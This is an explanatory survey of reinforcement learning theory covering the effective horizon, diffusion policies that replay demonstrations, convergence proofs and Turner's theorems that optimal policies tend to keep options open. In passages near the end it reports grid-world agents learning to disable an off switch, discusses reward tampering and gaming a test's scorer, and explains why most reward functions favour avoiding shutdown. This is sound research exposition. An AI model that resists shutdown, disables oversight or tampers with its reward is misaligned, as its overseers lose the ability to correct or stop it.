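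### The effective horizon

Du and colleagues, like Young and Sutton, designed their environments to cause failure. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied environments that researchers already used to test deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. They computed complete tables of transitions and rewards for 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games, and 33 grid worlds. The number of states ranged from tens to tens of millions. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps, and the researchers cut some short to keep the tables manageable.

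These tables made it possible to calculate theoretical predictions for each environment and compare them with the results of two standard algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and DQN (deep Q-network). Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

The best clue to success came from the Q-values of a policy that chooses every action at random. In the original corridor, this policy's Q-values for room 1 are 2.54 for left and 3.10 for right. Right also has the higher value in the other two rooms, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest random-policy value acts optimally. Laidlaw and colleagues found that such an agent acts optimally in 104 of the 155 environments.

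| Are the best actions under the random policy's Q-values optimal? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of those without it. The property fails when a good action leads to a high reward only if the agent also chooses well afterwards. Suppose one door gives a reward of 0.6, and another leads to a room with ten levers, of which one gives 1 and the others nothing. Pulling a lever at random gives an average reward of 0.1, so the first door looks better. An agent that tries every pair of actions still finds the good lever.

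The effective horizon measures how far ahead an agent has to look in this way and how many random trials it needs. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a simple algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy):

1. From the current state, try every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Choose the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and repeat the process from the next state.

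With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps. This equals T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For example, if four actions, k = 1 and m = 64 are enough, H is 1 + 3 = 4. With 50-step episodes, GORP then takes 640,000 steps, compared with about 3 × 10³¹ in the worst case.

In the combination lock with a visible position, the correct button always has the higher value under the random policy, but the difference at the start is so small that the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. Frequent rewards can make the effective horizon much shorter. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, it is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million training steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

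Laidlaw and colleagues compared several predictors of how long PPO would take and whether it would succeed.

| Predictor for PPO | Rank correlation with learning time | Typical factor of error | Correct predictions of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Bound for optimistic tabular learning | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's learning time | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

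The effective horizon ranked the environments about as well as DQN's results did. In 86% of environments, it also correctly predicted whether DQN would succeed, using the cut-off that worked best on those same environments. Always predicting success would have been right 75% of the time for DQN and 61% for PPO. The effective horizon was less accurate at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards would speed up learning, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

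GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which is enough only in a deterministic environment. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by making each environment repeat the previous action 25% of the time. In more than half of these environments, choosing the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy still earned at least 95% of the optimal return. They then replaced GORP with SQIRL, an algorithm that explores at random and trains a neural network to estimate the Q-values. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments where PPO and DQN both succeeded, and in none where both failed.

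These results help explain how deep learning can succeed where the worst-case bounds suggest it shouldn't, but they don't explain how networks generalise. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan list this among the limits of the effective horizon, along with the need for a complete table of the environment to compute it.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Later work found a large class of problems in which the action with the highest value under the random policy is always optimal. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, considered a language model that writes an answer token by token and earns a reward only if the answer is correct. Different choices never lead to the same text, so the possible texts form a tree. The random policy's Q-value for a token is the probability that random continuations produce a correct answer. This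 is above zero exactly when a correct answer is still possible, so an agent that always picks the token with the highest value will reach a correct answer if one exists.

The values in the theorem are still hard to estimate, because choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 produces a given correct answer of 100 tokens with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. The practical version, ROVER, therefore starts from a trained language model and represents the Q-values with that model's parameters. In tests on competition mathematics, it solved 8.2 percentage points more problems on the first attempt than existing methods. This result supports the simpler training method, but the proof doesn't cover ROVER's approximations.

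*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) connects the effective horizon to a flaw in models that choose each action as if their later actions will follow the old behaviour they learned from. In 140 random environments with 4 to 122 states, this flaw tended to be larger where the estimated effective horizon was longer.

Other work points to difficulties that a table of the environment doesn't capture. Conserva and colleagues trained agents on the same environments with different inputs, such as a short list of numbers or an image. The form of the input often affected performance more than the difficulty they calculated from the table using the distance between states and the gaps between actions. The effective horizon doesn't account for the form of the input either, because it depends only on transitions and rewards.

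A table cannot list every action in an environment with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot arm. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested two measures of difficulty based on the returns of neural networks with random weights. One measure rated a two-joint arm as easier to control than a one-joint arm. The other rated a task as easier when it gave reward only for reaching the target than when it rewarded progress along the way. Both results contradict what is known about these tasks.

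Long tasks remain difficult with a larger network too. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that enlarging networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, was not enough to master the hardest robot tasks from recorded data. Methods that shorten the agent's learning horizon did much better.

### Robots that replay their demonstrations

Some large networks may use their capacity to store examples. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues, 2026) argues that diffusion policies, a popular kind of robot controller, largely memorise a lookup table of actions. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a sequence of movements that fits the camera images. According to the paper's first version (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), these networks typically have over 100 million parameters but learn from only 50 to 200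 demonstrations.

Researchers trained a policy to pick up a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. When they put the cup between the training positions, the policy almost exactly repeated one of the demonstrations. If it had learned how movements depend on the cup's position, it should have produced a movement between the demonstrated ones. It also repeated a demonstration almost exactly when they showed it pictures of a cat and a dog.

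They measured this by comparing each movement with the closest training movement. The score is 1 for an exact copy and 0.5 for a movement halfway between the two closest training movements. For example, if those two are 10 centimetres apart on average and the robot's movement is 1 centimetre from the closest, the score is 0.9. The diffusion policy's scores stayed close to 1, even with the unrelated pictures. A high score means that the robot copied a training movement, whether or not the movement was useful.

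To test whether copying demonstrations could account for the diffusion policy's performance, researchers built an explicit lookup table. A small network turns the camera images and the arm's position into a short code, and the program finds the nearest code from the demonstrations and replays the movements stored with it. With relatively small sets of demonstrations, this method matched the diffusion policy's performance. In the 2026 results, the lookup method took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 for the diffusion policy, and used 45.5 megabytes instead of 5.3 gigabytes. It can also flag an image as unfamiliar when no stored code is close.

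This lookup table is much smaller than a tabular policy, which would need an entry for every possible image. Its entries are the demonstrated movements, and a network with shared parameters selects one for each new image. Both controllers therefore generalise to new images, even if they don't produce new movements. The tests compare only outputs, so they don't show that the diffusion policy finds its movements by the same steps as the explicit table.

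Not all robot networks behave this way. He and colleagues ran the same tests on two other controllers. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, produced new movements but was brittle when the images were unfamiliar. GR00T, a large model for robots, sometimes interpolated and sometimes copied.

Whether a network copies its training data also depends on how much data it has. In a simple test, the researchers trained diffusion networks to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters reproduced its training points when it had only 20 of them, but learned the whole outline when it had 100,000. Copying by a robot trained on 30 demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a network trained on far more data also works by lookup.

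## Why proofs use tables, and what convergence proofs guarantee

Engineers mostly train neural networks, but theorists still prove many results for the unrestricted policy class, which always contains an optimal policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) contrasts such complete classes with restricted ones, like the policies a given neural network can produce. For a restricted class, a theorem can guarantee at most a policy about as good as the best one in the class.

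A restricted class of policies may not have a single best policy. For example, suppose an agent in one of two rooms can stay or move to the other room. It earns 1 for every step that it begins in room 2, and the discount factor is 0.5. The optimal policy moves from room 1 and stays in room 2, for a return of 1 starting in room 1 and 2 starting in room 2. If the agent's table has only one row for both rooms, the best policy starting in room 1 is to always move, for a return of 0.67, but the best policy starting in room 2 is to always stay, for a return of 2. A theorem about "the optimal policy" in this class would therefore first have to specify where the agent starts.

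A complete class also makes failures easier to explain. If an algorithm ends up with a bad table, the cause must be the reward, the data or the algorithm, because a good table exists. With shared parameters, the representation is another possible cause, as it was in Young and Sutton's five-state environment. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) accept that the tabular setting is limiting but regard understanding it as a necessary first step.

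### The polytope of visit distributions

The unrestricted class also has a geometric advantage. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the visit distributions of all policies form the convex hull of those of the deterministic policies, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them. With S states and A actions, a visit distribution has S × A entries. Arrivals and visits must balance in each state, which gives S equations and leaves S × (A − 1) dimensions. The corridor above therefore has three dimensions, and the pair of rooms has two.

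The shape for the two rooms can therefore be drawn in two dimensions. The agent starts in either room with equal probability. A policy's horizontal position is d(1, move), the share of its discounted visits in which it moves out of room 1. Its vertical position is d(2, move), the same share for room 2.

```
0.50                     D
0.45                 *  *
0.40             *     *
0.35         *        *
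0.30     *           *
0.25 C              *
0.20 *             *
0.15 *            *
0.10 *           *
0.05 *          *
0.00 A * * * * B
     0        0.25      0.5
```

| Corner | Room 1 | Room 2 | d(1, move) | d(2, move) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | move | stay | 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | stay | move | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| D | move | move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

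Every policy has a point inside this quadrilateral or on its edge. The corners are the deterministic policies, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that this holds in general. The visit distribution of a deterministic policy can't be a mixture of two different distributions, because both would have to avoid every action that the policy avoids, which would make them the same.

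Value is linear on this shape. The share of visits to room 2 is 0.5 + d(1, move) − d(2, move), and dividing by 1 − γ = 0.5 gives a value of 1 + 2d(1, move) − 2d(2, move). Points of equal value lie on parallel lines, and the value rises towards the lower right and peaks at B. A different reward would change the slope of the lines, but at least one corner would still be optimal. This gives a second proof that some deterministic policy is optimal. There are also no local peaks, because a straight line leads from any point to the optimum and the value never falls along it. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that visit distributions also let theorists set aside the recursive structure of the expected return.

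Mixing works differently here than in the policy table. An agent that tosses a coin at the start and follows B or D throughout has a point halfway between the points for B and D. The stationary policy at that halfway point always moves from room 1 and moves from room 2 with probability 0.4, whereas averaging the two policy tables would give 0.5 for room 2.

A restricted class covers only part of the shape. The agent with one row for both rooms can reach only the diagonal from A to D, where every policy has a value of 1. Another agent might be required to use the same probability for moving from room 1 as for staying in room 2. Its points form a curve from C to B through (0.25, 0.25), which misses the midpoint between C and B. If a proof averages two policies in this class, the result can therefore fall outside the class.

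*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a different shape, in which a policy's coordinates are its values from each state. B would be at (1, 2), with a higher value from room 1 than any other policy and at least as high a value from room 2. This shape changes with the rewards, but the shape of the visit distributions depends only on the transitions, the discount factor and the starting distribution.

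### What a theorem requires of a trained agent

Theorems about tables differ in what must be true of a trained agent before they apply to it.

| Subject of the theorem | Example | Condition for a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy in an environment | No policy earns more than 2 from either of the two rooms. | The agent acts in that environment. |
| Optimal policies | Every optimal policy in the corridor goes right in all three rooms. | The agent's policy is optimal for the reward in question. |
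| Where an algorithm ends up | Q-learning's table converges to the optimal Q-values. | The agent learns by that algorithm, under the theorem's conditions and for long enough. |

A claim about every policy applies to neural networks too, because a network's behavior is a policy. Claims about optimal policies, including the theorems about keeping options open, are harder to apply, because the network's policy must be shown to be optimal. A high return doesn't show this, since an agent can earn almost all the available reward and still act badly in states it rarely reaches. A convergence theorem could show that training leads to an optimal policy, but only if the training meets the theorem's conditions.

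### Q-learning with infinitely many updates

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and he and Peter Dayan published a proof of its convergence in 1992. The theorem covers any MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. It guarantees that the Q-table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 under two conditions:

- The agent updates the entry for every state-action pair infinitely often.
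- For each entry, the learning rates lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

The learning rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meet the second condition because their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64. If the rates shrink too fast, learning stops early. For example, the rates 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … add up to only 1/2, and the entry's starting value keeps 58% of its weight forever. If the rates don't shrink at all, random rewards keep pushing the entry up and down. With a constant rate of 0.5, the latest observation always has half the weight.

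Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a proof that covers Q-learning and some related algorithms. In outline, it works as follows:

1. If the largest error in the table is D, the average target of an update is wrong by at most γD, for the same reason that the Bellman equation has only one solution.
2. Individual targets vary around their average because rewards and next states are random. The shrinking learning rates average out this variation.
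3. After enough updates to every entry, the largest error is therefore barely more than γD, and the same argument applies again.

With γ = 0.9 and a starting error of 10, the bound falls to about 9, then 8.1, and drops below 0.1 after about 44 rounds. The agent's choices can become optimal before the values are exact. In the corridor, the best action's value is at least 0.9 higher than the other's in every room, so an agent that picks the action with the higher estimated value acts optimally once every error is below 0.45.

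The theorem gives no bound on the number of updates needed to get close to the correct values. Suppose a room has no exit, no rewards and only one action, and its table entry starts at 10 when the correct value is 0. With learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.1 after n updates, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many updates. Bounds such as Zurek and Chen's specify how much data is enough, but they apply to other algorithms.

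The requirement of infinitely many updates also excludes environments with traps. An agent that enters a room with no exit can never again update the entries for the rooms outside. And the proof relies on separate entries, because when states share values, an update that corrects the value of one state can increase the error in another.

### Softmax policies that improve step by step

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. With a softmax table, each step changes every preference θ(s, a) in proportion to its effect on the expected return:

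change in θ(s, a) = η × d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here η is the step size, d(s) is the share of discounted visits to state s, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The advantage A(s, a) is the Q-value of the action minus the value of the state under the current policy. An action's preference grows slowly when its probability is very low, even if its advantage is large.

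Methods that climb a gradient can get stuck on a local peak. The value has no such peaks on the polytope of visit distributions, but as a function of the preferences it isn't concave, so the standard guarantees for gradient ascent don't apply. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless proved that the value from every state converges to the optimum under three conditions:

- The algorithm uses exact gradients, which it can compute only if it knows the environment.
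- Every state has some chance of being the starting state.
- The step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8, or 0.000125 for γ = 0.9.

The proof first shows that no step lowers the value of any state, so the values rise towards a limit. If that limit were below the optimum, some action in some state would eventually have a positive advantage at every step, meaning that its value would stay above the policy's value in that state. Because the gradient tends to zero, the probability of this action would have to tend to zero too. But each step would also raise the action's preference, and most of the proof shows that its probability can't tend to zero under these conditions.

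The condition on starting states matters. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of states in which the agent always starts at one end and the reward is at the other. The table entries are the action probabilities themselves. Each state has four actions, and only one leads towards the reward. Suppose the policy takes that action less than a quarter of the time in every state. If H, the parameter that sets the chain's length, is 600, the proof's bounds imply that the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹ and that the return is at least 75 below the optimum of about 221. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is close to zero would stop at this policy, even with exact gradients.

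Mei and colleagues also proved a rate of convergence. After t steps, the shortfall is at most a constant divided by t, so taking ten times as many steps reduces this bound to a tenth. They showed that the method can't converge faster than this rate in the long run. For a single state with K actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy that starts with equal probabilities, the shortfall is at most 5K²/t. With three actions, it is at most 0.01 after 4,500 steps.

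In general, the constant depends on the lowest probability the best action has during training. Mei and colleagues show this with three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Starting probabilities | Result with a step size of 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | close to optimal after 100 steps |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | more than 7,000 steps to leave the second-best action |

The difference comes from the update rule. In the second case, the policy starts with an average reward of 0.149, so both good actions have large advantages. But the second-best action is five times as likely as the best one, so its preference grows more than four times as fast. Once the policy takes the second-best action most of the time, the average reward is close to 0.9. The best action then has an advantage of only about 0.1 and a tiny probability, so its preference barely grows.

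Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how bad this can get when there are many states. Their environments have at most three actions per state. The algorithm has exact gradients, starts with equal probabilities for all actions, and gives every state the same chance of being the start. Even so, reducing the average shortfall to 0.07 can take at least on the order of

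S^(2^(c/(1 − γ))) / η

steps, where c is a positive constant that the paper leaves unspecified. The result applies to discount factors above 0.96 and sufficiently large numbers of states.

The environment contains a chain of important states, each dependent on earlier ones. From the third state onwards, each state's convergence time is at least on the order of the 1.5th power of that of the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes a million steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 10⁹, 3 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10²⁰ steps. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, a 2023 survey of these results, attributes the slowness to the probability of the best action getting close to zero, as in the example with three actions.

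This result is consistent with the convergence theorem, because even these runs eventually reach the optimum. But convergence to the optimal policy may not happen within a training run of practical length. The constant in the bound of Mei and colleagues can include a number this large.

A common change to the algorithm, adding a bonus for randomness (entropy), can remove the problem by keeping rare actions from disappearing. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, although the policy the algorithm approaches stays slightly random and so isn't quite optimal for the original reward.

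The natural policy gradient, in its softmax form, changes each preference in proportion to the action's advantage, regardless of how often the state is visited or how probable the action is. A good but rare action therefore gains preference as fast as a common one with the same advantage. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, however many states there are. For γ = 0.99 and an error of 1, that is 20,000 steps. Li and colleagues suggest this helps explain the success of PPO, which builds on the natural policy gradient. However, the guarantee covers tables with exact gradients, while PPO usually trains neural networks on samples.

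### The same reward with different results

In an ordinary MDP with one optimal policy, Q-learning and the softmax policy gradient approach the same behaviour if their convergence conditions hold. Langlois and Everitt studied environments in which the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose, for example because a motor is faulty or a supervisor steps in. They proved that different algorithms can then converge to different policies even with the same reward.

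Suppose a path forks. The safe branch earns 6, and the other leads to a ledge. On the ledge, walking on earns 10 and stepping off earns nothing, but half the time wind makes the agent step off whatever it chose. Without discounting, an agent that tries to walk on earns 5 on average, so the safe branch is better.

| Algorithm | Estimated value of the ledge | Branch it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10, for the best action there | ledge |
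| Virtual Sarsa | 10, for the action the policy would choose there | ledge |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5, for the actions the agent actually executes there | safe |
| Direct search over policies | compares total returns of 5 and 6 | safe |

Q-learning records each result under the executed action, so it correctly learns that walking on earns 10 and stepping off earns 0. Its updates then use the highest next value, on the assumption that the agent will be able to take the better action. Sarsa, another tabular algorithm, uses the value of a particular next action instead. Langlois and Everitt distinguish a version that uses the action chosen by the policy from one that uses the action the agent actually takes. Direct search ignores the structure of the environment and keeps whichever policy has the highest observed return.

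Q-learning converges here, but its table reaches the exact optimal values of an environment without wind, even though all its training data came from the windy one. Empirical Sarsa accounts for changes to its later actions but not to its present one, so it can also miss the highest return. Empirical Sarsa's equations sometimes have no solution, and the convergence theorem covers only cases where a solution exists.

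The experiments showed the same split. In a small grid world, drinking whisky earned a little reward but made later actions partly random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa learned to drink it, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolutionary search avoided it. In another grid world, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it disabled its off switch. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa or evolutionary search learned to disable the switch, while those trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa did not. Ignoring such changes can therefore be a defect or an advantage, depending on what causes them. In both environments, the reward function alone did not predict what the agent would learn.

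### Do trained agents maximise reward?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether convergence theorems are evidence that trained agents pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that agents trained with policy gradient methods such as PPO generally won't make reward their main goal. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

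In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was probably processing information about rubbish and bins when it earned the reward, so training strengthens those computations. Training doesn't strengthen computations about the button unless the robot was already acting on predictions about it. A robot that later understands the button may avoid pressing it, because that would change its goals and leave the rubbish on the floor.

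Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when it bins the rubbish, training selects for binning rubbish as much as for reward. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people don't make that their overriding goal.

Convergence theorems seem to contradict Turner, since they guarantee a policy with the highest possible return. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, value iteration would pass its high value back through the table until the agent set off to get it. Turner replies that people can avoid addiction by never trying the drug. An agent that tried every action in every situation would soon destroy itself, so real agents won't explore like this, and he concludes that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit". The Q-learning theorem requires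 the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, but a language model produces only a tiny fraction of the possible texts during training. An agent that could set its own learning rate to zero would also violate the theorem's condition on learning rates.

Defenders of the theorems reply that the theorems idealise a tendency engineers see in practice. Engineers place the reward where they want the agent to go, and the agent usually goes there. If this didn't work reasonably well, nobody would use the algorithms. This success is good evidence about how agents behave in situations similar to those in training. It is weaker evidence about situations where getting the reward and finishing the task require different actions, because an agent that pursues the reward and one that pursues the task behave identically when the same actions achieve both.

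In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason, independent of any convergence theorem, to expect reward-seeking. If a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. He doubts that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to value the task instead, unless reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, a condition he considers extremely strong. Steve Byrnes replies that the two may coincide in the first few examples an agent meets. If the agent comes to value the task at that stage, and understands its situation, it might avoid the experiences that would change its goal. Lukas Finnveden finds this less plausible when the reward always differs slightly from the task. With human feedback, for example,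 a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest.

The theorems can't show what an agent wants, because they concern only its return. The corridor's policy table gives "right" in every room whether or not anything in the agent represents the reward. But the theorems do imply that an agent will end up tampering with its reward if the environment includes a way to do so, tampering earns more than any alternative, and the theorems' conditions hold. Turner's reply therefore depends on agents not exploring tampering enough for training to reinforce it.

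A model's behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret in these terms. If a language model spent much of a programming test finding out how the scorer works, this would fit Christiano's prediction better than it would fit a model that pursues only its task. But a model trying to complete the task also has reason to find out how it will be judged, and the scorer in a test is not necessarily the source of reward in training. To meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, the model would have to reliably give up completing the task to get a higher reward. Even a model that did so would give the convergence theorems little support, because it could have learned to pursue high scores from a limited number of training tasks in which doing so increased its reward, without visiting every state or coming close to an optimal policy.

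## Theorems that optimal policies tend to keep options open

A convergence theorem predicts an agent's behaviour only once the reward is specified. Some AI researchers nevertheless expect capable agents to share certain habits whatever their rewards. For example, staying switched on helps with almost any goal, because an agent can achieve very little once it is switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence, and he lists survival, resources and better technology among the means that are useful for many goals.

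*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves theorems that formalize part of this idea. The theorems hold the environment fixed and compare how many reward functions make each action optimal. In environments with a certain kind of symmetry, the action that keeps more options open is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the alternative.

### One final room or two

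An agent begins in a start room. Going left takes it through a passage to room A. Going right takes it through another passage, from which it can choose room B or room C. Rooms A, B and C have no exits.

```
A <--- left passage <--- start ---> right passage ---> B

|

+----------> C
```

Each room and passage has its own reward, which the agent earns on every step it spends there. Suppose the agent maximises its average reward per step over unlimited time. The rewards in the start room and the passages then don't affect the average, because the agent spends only one step in each. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the final rooms.

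| Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. A swapping argument proves, without listing the cases, that right must be best in at least as many as left. The argument also works when the agent discounts later rewards and the rewards in the passages count. With a discount factor of 0.5, the rewards after the first move are worth half the reward in the passage plus half the reward in the final room.

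1. Take any reward function that makes left strictly better. For example, let the left passage give 4 and room A give 6, so that going left is worth 5. Let the right passage give 2, room B give 3 and room C give 1, so that going right is worth at most 2.5.
2. Swap the rewards of the two passages, and swap the rewards of rooms A and B.
3. Going right and then to B is now worth 5, which is what going left was worth before. Going left is now worth 2.5, which is what going to B was worth before.
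4. Since going to B was worth less than going left before the swap, going right is now strictly better.
5. Making the same swaps again restores the original rewards. Two different reward functions therefore can't turn into the same one, and every function that favours left has a partner of its own that favours right.

Swapping A and B in the table pairs the first row with the third, the second with the fourth, and the last two with each other. In the last two rows, C has the highest reward and right is the best action, which is why right is best in a majority of rows.

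### Power as an average over reward functions

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how much reward an optimal agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R drawn from some probability distribution, V∗(s) is the optimal value of state s under R, and R(s) is the reward for s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The weights on the remaining steps, γ, γ², …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the power of every state.

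For example, let the reward of each room be a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The left passage leads only to A, where the agent expects a reward of 1/2 per step, so the passage has a power of 1/2. The right passage leads to both B and C, and the agent can choose the better one. The higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so this passage has a power of 2/3. With k final rooms to choose from, the power would be k/(k + 1).

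These numbers depend on the reward distribution. If only room A ever gave a reward, the left passage would have more power than the right. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across a distribution's orbit, the set of all its permuted versions. A permutation changes which state has which reward but not the amounts. A comparison holds for "most" reward distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions agree with it as disagree, not counting ties.

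A distribution that treats all states alike, such as the one with random numbers, has only one version, so the comparison must hold for that version. A single known reward function also has an orbit. If all six places in the example have different rewards, its orbit contains 720 versions, and going right is the best long-run choice in 480 of them.

### When one set of options contains a copy of another

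The general theorems replace the rooms with visit distributions, which here count the discounted visits to each state. The left passage allows only one distribution, with one visit to the passage and then γ/(1 − γ) discounted visits to A. The right passage allows two, one for ending in B and one for ending in C. Swapping the names of the two passages, and of rooms A and B, turns the left passage's distribution into the right passage's distribution for B. The right passage's set of distributions therefore contains a copy of the left passage's set.

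Formally, a set A contains a copy of a set B if some relabelling of the states turns every member of B into a member of A. The relabelling may only swap states in pairs, so that applying it twice changes nothing, as step 5 of the swapping argument requires.

Turner and colleagues prove two results that hold for every discount factor:

- If the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward distributions.
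- If the visit distributions that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, the first action is optimal at least as often for most reward distributions. This requires that the agent can reach the states on either side only by making this choice.

The first action also leads to at least as much power, provided the agent can't return to the choice after taking the second action. Visit distributions that are never the only best option don't affect the comparison of power between states. For instance, if two rooms are connected and the agent can stay in either, alternating between them is never better than every alternative.

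A copy has to match in timing as well as in layout. If the right passage has one extra room, the agent reaches B a step later than it would reach A, and no relabelling of the states can make the two paths match. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetries are hard to find, so they also prove a version for agents that maximise average reward, where only the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run matters. The extra room makes no difference in this version, and going right is still best in four cases out of six.

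This version applies when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes that could be uniquely best. For most reward distributions, an optimal policy is then at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

### Why most rewards favour avoiding shutdown

A model of an environment often represents shutdown as a state with no exit. Suppose the agent could also stay forever in some other state. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping the rewards of these two states makes the other one best. For most reward functions, it is therefore better to end up somewhere other than shutdown. If an environment has 1,000 final states with different rewards and shutdown is one of them, shutdown is the best in one out of every 1,000 permutations of those rewards.

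The same is true of each of the other 999 states. A robot that can stand still anywhere in a room will tend not to stay forever on one particular spot, though it may well cross that spot on its way to another. Shutdown is different because the agent can't pass through it, so any policy that tends not to end there must avoid entering it.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a final state that shows the last screen. Most reward functions over the game's states, including many unrelated to its usual score, make it optimal in the long run to avoid the ghost.

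The long-run theorem covers only agents that maximise average reward. Power varies continuously with the discount factor, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 still does when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave how often such an action is optimal at those discount factors to later work.

These theorems don't determine what an agent with a known reward function will do. The orbit also includes a function that gives its highest reward to shutdown, and an optimal agent with that function shuts itself down.

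### The count depends on the states

The count would favor going left if room A, at the end of the left passage, were ten rooms and the agent could choose among them. The highest reward could then be in any of 12 rooms, only two of them on the right, so going right would be best in 2 cases out of 12 instead of 4 out of 6. Critics conclude that the theorems depend on an arbitrary decision about how to draw the environment.

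A related objection supposes that a student records each of the agent's actions in a blog that nobody reads, and that the modeller includes the blog's content in the state. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the environment becomes a tree with the same number of branches everywhere, and every state has the same power.

Turner replies in *MDPs are not subjective* that engineers fix the states when they build the agent. They decide what information the policy receives and what its outputs do, and the environment determines what follows each action. The claim that Pac-Man's final screen is really an enormous number of different states is about the encoding, and anyone can check that it is false. If it were true, a reward function could assign those states different rewards, and optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost.

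This reply works for a finished agent, but engineers could build two agents for the same job and encode their states differently. One might receive a full camera image and the other a short list of numbers. The theorems could then have different implications for the two agents, so a prediction about future agents needs an assumption about how engineers will encode their states.

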